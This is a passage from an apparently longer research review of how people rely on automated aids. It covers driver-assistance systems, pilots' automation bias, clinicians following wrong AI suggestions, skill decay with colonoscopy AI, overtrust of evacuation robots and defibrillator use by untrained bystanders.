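Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second half of the month, their distraction while using it had more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning.

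The instructors had emphasised the system's limits to groups A and B, and its benefits to group C. That could explain why only the first two groups began cautiously. If so, the effect of the warning wore off within weeks. But group C also had newer software, and the researchers had recruited its members partly for the distance they drove on motorways, so the trial cannot separate the effects of instruction, software and motorway driving.

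Groups A and B also used Pilot Assist very little. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group A used it for a combined one hour, and those in group B for a combined 36 minutes, so group B's 24.7 per cent is only about nine minutes of distraction. Group B's overall increase in distraction was statistically significant and group A's was not, but both groups spent significantly more time on activities such as eating and grooming.

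Some of the increase may have come from changes in who used the system. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some cautious drivers tried Pilot Assist and then decided against it. If a cautious driver is distracted 5 per cent of the time and a bold one 20 per cent, and both use the system equally in the first two weeks, the average is 12.5 per cent. If the cautious driver then stops using it, the average rises to 20 per cent, though neither driver has become less attentive.

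Sources differ on what the best-known figure from these trials compares. A correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month of using Pilot Assist as at the start. In the 2024 analysis of group A, however, a ratio of about 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the same two weeks. The odds were about 9.5 times as high as in the first two weeks of Pilot Assist. Drivers still had both hands off the wheel for only 6.2 per cent of the time in those later weeks.

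None of the trials tested how drivers would react to a sudden hazard. A distracted driver is more likely to miss a hazard, but the automation may also prevent some crashes. Reagan and colleagues consider the overall effect on safety unclear. They cite a 2023 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues that came closer to testing an emergency. Drivers using partial automation turned to other activities and then did not recover when the automation failed unexpectedly, although the researchers had told them to watch for failures.

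Experience does not always make the work feel easier. Reagan and colleagues also describe research by McDonnell and colleagues, who retested drivers after six weeks with partially automated cars. The drivers' workload was higher with the automation than in manual driving. Since their first test, it had fallen on a simple motorway but not on a more complex one. Drivers may relax only on roads they think the system can handle.

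### Learning to satisfy the monitor

Many cars try to prevent inattention by reminding the driver to hold the wheel. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a second trial, in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered a little over 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on.

Autopilot checked for small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a reminder, and if the driver did not respond, it gave stronger warnings and could eventually stop the car. Drivers received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of them, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently was not moving it enough.

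Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per mile rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of stronger warnings fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how quickly they needed to respond. They also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away from the road, doing other things or keeping both hands off the wheel.

After a month, these drivers understood the reminders better, and some used that knowledge to pay less attention to driving. Similarly, operators whose employer requires them to click "confirm" before accepting an aid's advice might learn to click faster without getting better at checking the advice.

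### Taking over from a car that drives itself

More advanced systems drive the car themselves under certain conditions, so the driver may look away from the road. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) define take-over time as the time from this signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

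Recent reviews disagree about whether experience shortens takeover time. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, examined 143 papers and concluded that people with more experience of automated driving take over faster. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, report that earlier studies found that drivers with more general driving practice, or more familiarity with assistance systems, take over better than novices but no faster.

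Researchers may disagree partly because they count different things as experience. Schnebelen and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which people who had taken over before did so faster. Practising a take-over could make people quicker at it, while years of ordinary driving help them choose what to do next. A routine user whose system rarely hands back control would get little of this practice.

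Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that drivers with little time tend to take over quickly but badly, while those with more time take longer and perform better, up to a point. Average take-over times also varied between studies, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds in one set of 520 cases. Times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, so a small advantage for experienced users in a simulator may not carry over to the road.

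Schnebelen and colleagues tested how well 118 people took over from a self-driving car in a simulator, and analysed the results of 113. Each person read a text for about six minutes while the car drove itself. The car ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, while two faster cars approached from behind in the other lane. The driver could move between the two faster cars, slow down and let both pass, or brake to a stop.

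Schnebelen and colleagues tried to predict which drivers would avoid a collision in a scenario similar to one where 59 per cent had crashed in an earlier study. Their best statistical model was right about 71 per cent of the time. Drivers did better if they had good spatial working memory, could accurately follow a moving target by hand, and drove long distances each year. Annual mileage reflects driving practice, which is domain expertise. Experience with the automated system can hardly explain the differences, because every driver had practised switching it on and off only twice before the test.

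## Do experienced professionals catch the aid's mistakes?

The drivers who coped best when a self-driving car handed back control were those who drove most each year, and none of them had much experience of the automated system. Pilots, ship's officers and doctors usually have both domain expertise and system experience, because the two build up together over a career. These may have opposite effects when the aid is wrong, since skill in the job gives an operator independent grounds for doubting the advice, while years of correct advice give reasons not to check it. If a study reports only that "experienced" people did well or badly, an employer can't tell whether daily use of the aid affected their performance.

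### A false fire alert in the cockpit

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. All flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens and automated systems do much of the work that pilots once did with dials and charts. They were expert pilots who also used cockpit automation routinely. The researchers did not compare them with pilots who lacked either the expertise or the routine use, so the results show how pilots with both performed, but not what each contributed.

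The automation failed several times without alerting the pilots. For example, a new altitude might not load correctly into the flight system, although the error was visible on the displays. Pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures. Such misses are called omission errors.

The simulator also displayed a false alert for an engine fire. A real fire would have produced other signs, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that pilots had been reminded of five of them. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, a commission error. Afterwards, pilots tended to remember signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. Similarly, some students in the AutoCAMS experiment remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low.

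Shutting down the engine was an understandable response to an alert that is usually right. Suppose that leaving a burning engine running is 50 times as harmful as shutting down a healthy one. If the chance of a real fire is q, shutting down is the better choice when 50q is greater than 1 − q, or when q exceeds 1/51 (about 2 per cent). A pilot with no time to check should therefore act on the alert. But these pilots could have looked for the other signs of fire, and finding none should have considerably lowered their estimate of q.

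The 55 per cent omission rate is harder to interpret, because pilots might also overlook a wrong altitude in a cockpit without automation. In *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that compared students with and without an aid. All 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map, and half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges and map were always accurate.

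The pilots and students did different tasks, so their error rates can't be compared to see which group was better at catching mistakes. The student experiment still makes it more likely that automation caused many of the pilots' omissions. A second person on the flight deck may not solve the problem either. In another experiment, Skitka found that pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, and she reports that two-pilot crews in a parallel NASA simulation were still prone to these errors.

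Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots formally accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had described the same pattern among students and commercial pilots, though some of the same pilots may appear in both studies. This pattern does not establish that feeling accountable causes pilots to check more, because a careful pilot may both feel accountable and check thoroughly.

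### Wrong advice about an unfamiliar hazard

The aircraft icing experiment from the first section, reported in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), tested 27 pilots in three groups of nine. One group used the diagnostic display, one used the display that also recommended a response, and one had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft.

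When ice stalls the wing, the pilot usually recovers by lowering the nose. When it stalls the tailplane, the pilot does nearly the opposite and pulls back on the controls. A pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis of where the ice is can therefore make the situation worse.

Pilots with either display handled the ice better than those with no aid when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did the most harm when the display gave instructions, and when the pilot was unfamiliar with that type of icing.

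Each pilot flew approaches with both familiar and unfamiliar icing, so differences between experienced and inexperienced pilots cannot explain the effect of familiarity. The effect also comes from knowing the hazard, not the aid. This is worrying for emergencies because many are rare, and an operator with thousands of hours in the job may still have little experience with the particular fault that the aid has misdiagnosed.

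The experiment cannot show whether years of using either display would have helped, since nobody used one for longer than the simulated flights. A recent study of military aviators has the same limitation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 aviators do several simulated flying tasks at once, with automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. The aviators scored better the more of the time they used the automation. Their stated trust did not predict how much they used it, but they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high.

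Ranes and colleagues did not test whether the aviators would overrule wrong advice, but their study makes it plausible that professionals under pressure also accept wrong prompts more readily. If so, expertise would protect them less in an emergency.

### Recovering a ship without knowing what went wrong

Dynamic-positioning operators are a clearer case of routine use. Dynamic positioning is a computer system that holds a ship in place, for example beside an oil platform. It uses readings from position, wind and motion sensors to control the propellers and thrusters. Like adaptive cruise control, it acts directly rather than just advising the operator, who has to take over if it fails or reaches its limits.

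Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues (2014), in *Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making*, interviewed 13 operators about critical incidents they had experienced. The operators had worked with dynamic positioning for an average of 12.9 years and at sea for 20.2 years. They described 24 incidents. Seven began with wind, waves or other outside forces, six with trouble in the power management or positioning system, six with human error, and five with faulty position references, failed components or a software problem.

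Operators expected trouble in only five of the 24 incidents. In 10, they identified the event that had started the problem while they were still assessing the situation, and in the other 14 they learned of it only afterwards. Yet in 19 incidents they realised that there was a problem before it became critical. In nine, therefore, they understood that something was wrong without having identified the first event. (The paper's abstract gives this number as 10, but its results give nine.)

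Øvergård and colleagues suggest that operators may not always build up situation awareness in order, from perception to understanding. Another explanation is that perception still came first, but these operators perceived a consequence, such as the ship moving off its position, without perceiving the original cause. A doctor can likewise see that a patient is seriously ill before finding the infection.

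The operators prevented an accident every time, partly because they did not need a full diagnosis to choose a safe response. In 18 incidents they followed a set procedure, such as withdrawing from the platform. In three they found a more efficient solution within the rules, and in three they knowingly broke a procedure because they judged they had enough time or power to hold position. All six departures from standard practice came in incidents the operators had not expected.

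Overruling an aid's diagnosis may require less knowledge than replacing it. An operator who can see that the diagnosis doesn't fit the situation, and who has a safe fallback, can act before working out the true cause. The students in the life-support study had no such fallback, because they had to identify the right fault to repair it.

The perfect record is not evidence that experienced operators usually recover, because the researchers selected only incidents that had ended without an accident. They also had no newcomers for comparison. One operator said he knew the ship's history and systems well enough to trace a problem from a change in thruster speed on the screen. Daily work with that ship's equipment probably helped, but one recollection is not enough to separate its effect from that of his 20 years of seamanship.

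### Do senior clinicians resist wrong advice better?

Most of the recent evidence on how professionals respond to an aid's wrong advice comes from medicine. In most of these studies, clinicians read scans or written cases rather than handle emergencies. Many of the aids were invented for the experiment, so the studies compare clinicians who differ in medical expertise but have almost no experience with the particular aid.

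In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
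| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the right grade when the aid suggested a wrong one. Even so, they were right only 45.5 per cent of the time in those cases, compared with 82.3 per cent when the suggestion was correct. Nobody graded the images without suggestions, so this difference combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. The very experienced group also had only five radiologists.

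Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 pictures of children's eardrums, for 30 seconds each. Participants first judged, without help, whether each ear was normal, was acutely infected, or had fluid behind the eardrum. They then judged the same pictures again in a different order, with suggestions from an invented AI that was wrong on three of them.

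| Clinical experience | Right suggestion: alone | Right suggestion: with aid | Wrong suggestion: alone | Wrong suggestion: with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64% | 81% | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67% | 83% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |

Hedman and colleagues conclude that the aid misled less experienced participants more often. However, wrong suggestions lowered the most experienced doctors' accuracy by 20 percentage points and the students' by 18. These doctors were still the most accurate because they had started ahead, and they kept 64 per cent of their original accuracy while the students kept about half. Whether expertise protects people from bad advice therefore depends partly on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of original accuracy.

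In the same data, participants were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. When they were first right and the aid then gave a wrong suggestion, they abandoned the right answer in 174 of 322 cases (54 per cent). When they were first wrong and the aid was right, they ended with a correct answer in 784 of 1,530 cases (51 per cent). Some of the changes may have been guesswork, because participants also switched to a wrong answer in 9 per cent of cases where they and the aid had both been right.

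The aid still improved overall accuracy from 64 to 75 per cent, because it was usually right. The three pictures it got wrong were harder than the others even without the aid. Real aids may also fail on the cases that people find hardest, in which case operators' expertise would help least when the aid is wrong.

Of these studies, the one on pathology comes closest to an emergency because it included time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates. In both sessions, they judged half the images under time pressure. In about 7 per cent of cases, experts changed a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

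People gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates that 30 per cent of cells are tumour cells, and the AI estimates 60 per cent. Weighting the two equally gives 45 per cent, an error half as large as the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues found that people with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided judgement, relied less on the AI.

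Relying less on an aid helps when it is wrong and hurts when it is right, so this does not prove that experienced people use advice better. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial that shows how much relying too little on a good aid can hurt. Doctors who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored only 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, against 74 per cent for doctors who could not, although the model alone scored 92 per cent.

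Where an aid has a narrower task, doctors can gain more. In a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also describes, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. They had 44 per cent less reading work and no higher rate of false positives. These figures cover both right and wrong advice in everyday practice, so they don't show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

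### Can doctors learn from outcomes that the aid is wrong?

A doctor who receives bad advice may find out later from what happens to the patient. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether seeing these outcomes corrects doctors' beliefs. They recruited 120 doctors and excluded 15 who answered a control question wrongly. The remaining 105 had an average of 13 years' professional experience. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to treat each one. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and half as less sensitive.

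The labels did not predict recovery. In both groups, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered. Each doctor made 60 decisions and learned after each one whether the patient had recovered, so they could have discovered that the AI was wrong.

On average, doctors treated 89 per cent of the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards, they rated the treatment's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Doctors therefore overestimated the treatment's effectiveness for the patients labelled highly sensitive but were about right for the others.

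The doctors' own decisions may have helped hide the error. At those treatment rates, the expected recovery rate was about 65 per cent for the "highly sensitive" patients (0.89 × 70 + 0.11 × 20) and about 48 per cent for the others (0.56 × 70 + 0.44 × 20). A doctor who only counted recoveries would see the first group doing better, as the AI had predicted. To find the error, the doctor had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients.

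In a second experiment, the treatment had no effect. The doctors failed to notice this, and they again generally trusted the labels. Anonymous internet users had shown the same pattern in earlier experiments, so professional training seems to have done little to prevent these mistakes.

The doctors in the experiments were domain experts only in a weak sense, since the disease was invented and they could know nothing about it. They were also new to the aid. But the result suggests that a doctor could follow a misleading aid for years, record every outcome and become more convinced that it works, because its advice influenced those outcomes.

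Plain feedback helps remove this obstacle, but clinicians may still accept a lot of bad advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and nine doctors review 21 short cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct.

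The nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 16 per cent of the correct ones. They also reported less trust in the wrong ones before seeing the answer. So they could partly tell bad advice from good, but often accepted advice they doubted. The first four recommendations were all correct, which may have misled them early on. The cases did not test long experience with the system or the nurses' ability to diagnose patients on their own, which is not usually a nurse's job.

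### Does teaching doctors about AI protect them?

Doctors might catch more mistakes if they knew how AI systems fail. A randomised trial in Pakistan (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to question them and how to assess their answers critically. The doctors then diagnosed six written cases and could consult the language model GPT-4o.

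The researchers gave half the doctors advice without deliberate errors and the other half advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent. So the training did not fully protect doctors from bad advice, even though consulting it was optional and they could use their ordinary reference sources.

The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. Untrained doctors might have scored, say, 60 per cent with the same bad advice, which would mean the training was worthwhile. The trial also had no group without AI, so the lower score does not show that flawed advice was worse than no advice. The training improved the doctors' general knowledge of AI, which is different from clinical skill or long experience with the particular aid.

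In Skitka's student experiment, students who were told only that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those who were taught about commission and omission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. Telling students that they must check every instruction, without explaining these errors, had no significant effect. Even the best group followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, and the explanation did not reduce omission errors.

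### Does daily use weaken the skill needed to overrule the aid?

Daily use of the aid might weaken an operator's domain expertise. A person who lets the aid do part of the job gets less practice at that part, and may be less able to recognise the aid's mistakes years later. Someone who uses the aid only in a crisis, and does the job by hand on ordinary days, would keep more of the skill but learn less about the aid.

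In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues looked for such losses among 16 airline pilots. According to Inside Science, the pilots flew routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, introduced failures and graded their performance. They also interrupted the pilots regularly to ask what they were thinking about.

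The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, though many said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising a failed instrument. Casner compared hand-eye skills to tying shoes or riding a bicycle, which people retain once they have learned them well.

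Recognising a failed instrument is similar to recognising that an aid has used bad data, which an operator must do to overrule it. A pilot might therefore fly well with the automation off but not realise when to switch it off. An employer who tested only manual control would miss this problem.

Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, or compare them with pilots who had never used it, so some may always have been weaker at these mental tasks. The researchers found that pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the tasks. They suggested that pilots may keep these skills if they stay actively involved in supervising the automation. Alternatively, less able pilots may let their minds wander more.

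The AutoCAMS students could still diagnose faults by hand after two hours with an aid, so any loss of that skill presumably takes longer. A 2025 study of colonoscopy suggests that months of using an aid may be enough. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

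Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor could use the system, so the same doctors worked sometimes with it and sometimes without it. Each was a specialist who had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

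Before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a statistically significant drop.

The decline may mean that doctors had come to depend on the aid, but other changes could also explain it. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI. The two periods also involved different patients, and statistical adjustment can correct only for the differences researchers recorded.

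The results with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations they did with the system, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Yet in a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, a similar aid raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Either the Polish system did little good, or adenomas had become rarer or harder to find by the second period. If they had, that would also explain part of the decline without AI.

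The study did not include centres that continued without AI, so it could not show whether detection fell there too. Sánchez classes the result as a signal from a single study, open to other explanations. Even if exposure to AI caused the decline, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 examinations. Doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the system to mark something. That habit might disappear quickly with practice, while a lost skill would need retraining.

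To catch an adenoma that the system has missed, a doctor has to search the screen much as if the system were off. A doctor who has become worse at searching without the aid would probably miss more of these adenomas, though Budzyń and colleagues did not test this.

Suppose an aid raises detection by 14.4 percentage points when it is on, as in the randomised trial, and using it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. A hospital's overall detection would rise if the aid were available for more than about 29 per cent of examinations, since 14.4 × 0.29 is about equal to 6 × 0.71. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different hospitals, and it leaves out the possibility that the aid fails in the patients who most need a skilled doctor.

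De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most research on AI-assisted decisions covers single sessions. The few longer studies mostly track trust and reliance, and do not test whether people can still reason without the aid. In one study de Jong cites, Riedl and Bogert followed chess players using AI feedback over time. Some players improved and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use the feedback.

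## What happens when people first meet the aid in an emergency?

People who use an aid only in emergencies may keep more of their own skill, but they have to decide how far to trust an aid they hardly know. Experiments with guide robots suggest that many real newcomers start with much more trust than the newcomer in the second section's example, who assumed that the aid was wrong half the time.

### Following a robot through smoke

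Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They recruited 26 people for the main experiment without mentioning an emergency. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled throughout by a hidden researcher, led each person to a conference room. For 13 people it took an efficient route. For the other 13 it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

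Each participant filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article in the conference room, with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked another way out, the doorway they had come in through.

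All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it blunder minutes earlier. A group of 13 is too small to show that everyone would follow such a robot. If only 79 per cent of people would, all 13 would still do so about one time in 20.

The researchers then tested another 16 people, in groups of five or six, with a robot that behaved worse. In some cases the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. For one group of six, it pointed during the emergency towards a dark room with furniture in the way. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives Robinette's totals for all 42 people: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, 11 of the 16 in the extra groups must have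 followed it too. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

### Did people make a mistake by following?

In the main experiment, the robot pointed to an exit, so its advice was not clearly wrong. Someone who assumed that the building's emergency robot knew where the fire was could reasonably have preferred its route to the familiar one. The main result therefore shows that people readily follow an aid they have only just met, but not that they fail to overrule it when it is wrong. The dark room tested that more directly. Only six people were sent there, and most of them did not go back the way they had come.

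Participants may also not have believed the fire was real. Wagner's slides about the experiment, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, report that they gave it low scores for realism, although their confusion scores changed noticeably. Anyone who thought the smoke was part of the study risked nothing by following the robot, and may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to. Wagner (2021) accepts in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that an unconvincing emergency produces data of uncertain value. Making it more convincing is difficult because people know they are in an experiment, and because they could hurt themselves if they panicked.

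People who afterwards rated the fire as unrealistic might still have felt some alarm when they opened the door. But we cannot infer from the experiment what proportion of people would follow a robot in a real fire.

The researchers suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. Wagner also thought that people overestimate how much robots know. According to the slides, participants concentrated on the robot and few noticed the exit sign, so some may never have weighed the sign against the robot. *The Development of Overtrust* adds that people in danger may hand responsibility to the machine. A brighter exit sign might help someone who had overlooked it, but probably not someone who was deferring to authority. The experiment did not separate these explanations, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) still described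 the effects of several other factors, such as people's attitudes to automation and the robot's humanlike appearance, as speculative.

### Why did the earlier mistake have so little effect?

In the AutoCAMS experiments, seeing the aid fail once made students less likely to follow it when it was wrong again. The same robotics researchers, Robinette, Howard and Wagner, had found something similar in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017). They asked internet users to find their way out of a virtual maze that resembled an office building. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. In one experiment they could earn a bonus for getting out quickly, and in the other they had to escape in time to "survive".

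Most people accepted help from a robot they knew nothing about. After it guided them badly, their self-reported trust fell by 53 per cent. People who still trusted it were much more likely to choose it again.

People had a clearer reason to apply what they had learned in the maze. The second round repeated the task at which the robot had just failed, and participants could decide whether to use the robot before they set off. Before the staged fire, the robot had failed to find a meeting room, which had little consequence for the participant. Someone could reasonably think that a robot that couldn't find a meeting room might still know the emergency exits.

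The AutoCAMS students could also check the readings if they doubted the aid, whereas a person who doubted the robot in a smoky hallway could only look for a sign or remember how they had come in.

A later virtual experiment described by Wagner suggests that having an alternative affects whether people follow a robot in an emergency. A robot guided people to a meeting room, with or without mistakes, and then an emergency began. The robot offered to lead them to an exit on the right. Some participants also saw a crowd running to the left. The table shows how many followed the robot.

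| | Robot had made no mistake | Robot had made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | Under 12% |

The earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed the aid by 15 percentage points when there was no crowd, and by more than 33 points when there was one. Experiencing a failure may therefore reduce following mainly by making people more willing to believe other evidence. Few people in the staged fire noticed the exit sign, so they had little other evidence.

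The virtual results only partly match those from the staged fire. When the virtual robots stood at junctions and pointed, instead of leading people all the way, only 27 per cent followed them, even with no mistake and no crowd. In the main smoke experiment, everyone followed a robot that pointed. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether screen experiments or staged emergencies better reflect how people behave in real emergencies.

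People also have to recognise a failure before they can learn from it. In pilot tests for the maze, some participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others did not understand that a robot repeatedly hitting a wall had failed. The researchers dropped these versions and kept failures that people noticed, so the fall in trust may be larger than an ordinary malfunction would cause.

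### Do newcomers trust every aid?

People new to an aid can trust it too much even without smoke or alarms. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people a rapid series of pictures, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had carried. A robot gave its answer, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its answers were actually random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time.

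When the robot disagreed, 135 people in a laboratory changed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and 423 people online did so 67 per cent of the time. In the laboratory, first answers were right in 72 per cent of trials, but accuracy after a disagreement was 54 per cent. Online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

Participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. They were unsure of their own memory, and those who were more confident in their first answer were more likely to keep it. Some reliance on the robot's opinion made sense, since nobody had told them it was guessing. Holbrook and colleagues note that the task was not particularly stressful and that they did not test soldiers or police officers, so the result may not carry over to professionals in an emergency.

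People do not trust a new aid with every task. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethics, people with a robot adviser often questioned whether a machine could understand morality. None wrote that they followed it blindly, though their accounts may not match how they made their decisions. The contrast may arise because recognising images seems a suitable job for a computer and moral judgement does not. Holbrook and colleagues likewise suggest that trust depends on how well an aid seems to fit the task. If so, aids that look technical and precise, as most emergency aids do, might mislead newcomers most easily.

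### A device for people who may use it once

Many people who use an automated external defibrillator (AED) will do so for the first time in an emergency. In some cardiac arrests the heart quivers instead of pumping, and an electric shock can restore its rhythm. The user sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the AED analyses the heart's rhythm through them to determine whether a shock would help. With a semi-automatic model, the user presses a button to give the shock, while a fully automatic model gives it on its own.

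In 1999, Gundry and colleagues compared 15 schoolchildren with 22 paramedics and emergency medical technicians in a mock cardiac arrest. The children took an average of 90 seconds from reaching the scene to giving a shock, and the professionals took 67, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *The Shocking Truth*. Everyone placed the pads appropriately and kept clear of the mannequin during the shock. *The Shocking Truth* describes the children as untrained, but Clinica's *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly* says they had received one minute of instruction.

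The professionals' 23-second lead could have come from medical skill or from practice with AEDs, and the comparison cannot separate the two. The lead is short compared with the time an ambulance may take to arrive. But the children had an easier job than a real bystander because they knew they were supposed to use the device. A bystander has to realise that someone's heart has stopped, find an AED and be willing to use it.

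Short instruction seems to help adults too. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005) tested 236 medical students in their first week at university, before they had taken any courses. The students used an AED in a mock cardiac arrest without training, then received brief general instruction and did better on a second attempt. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since they had already used the device once.

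Evidence from real emergencies is also encouraging. In 2002, Caffrey and colleagues reported on the first two years of public AEDs at Chicago's airports. Bystanders and staff revived 11 people whose hearts had been in fibrillation. In six cases the rescuers had no training or experience with AEDs, although three of these rescuers had medical degrees. The group was small, and results may be worse outside airports, which are crowded and have devices close at hand.

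Three features make an AED manageable for someone who has never used one. It has a single task, so the user does not have to search menus for the right function, as crews sometimes had to with the control-room displays they rarely used. It speaks each instruction when the user needs it, so they don't have to remember a course from years ago and can keep watching the patient. And it checks the heart's rhythm before it allows a shock. If a bystander attaches it to someone who has only fainted, it should detect that no shock is needed and not give one. In four of the Chicago cases, the device correctly advised against a shock.

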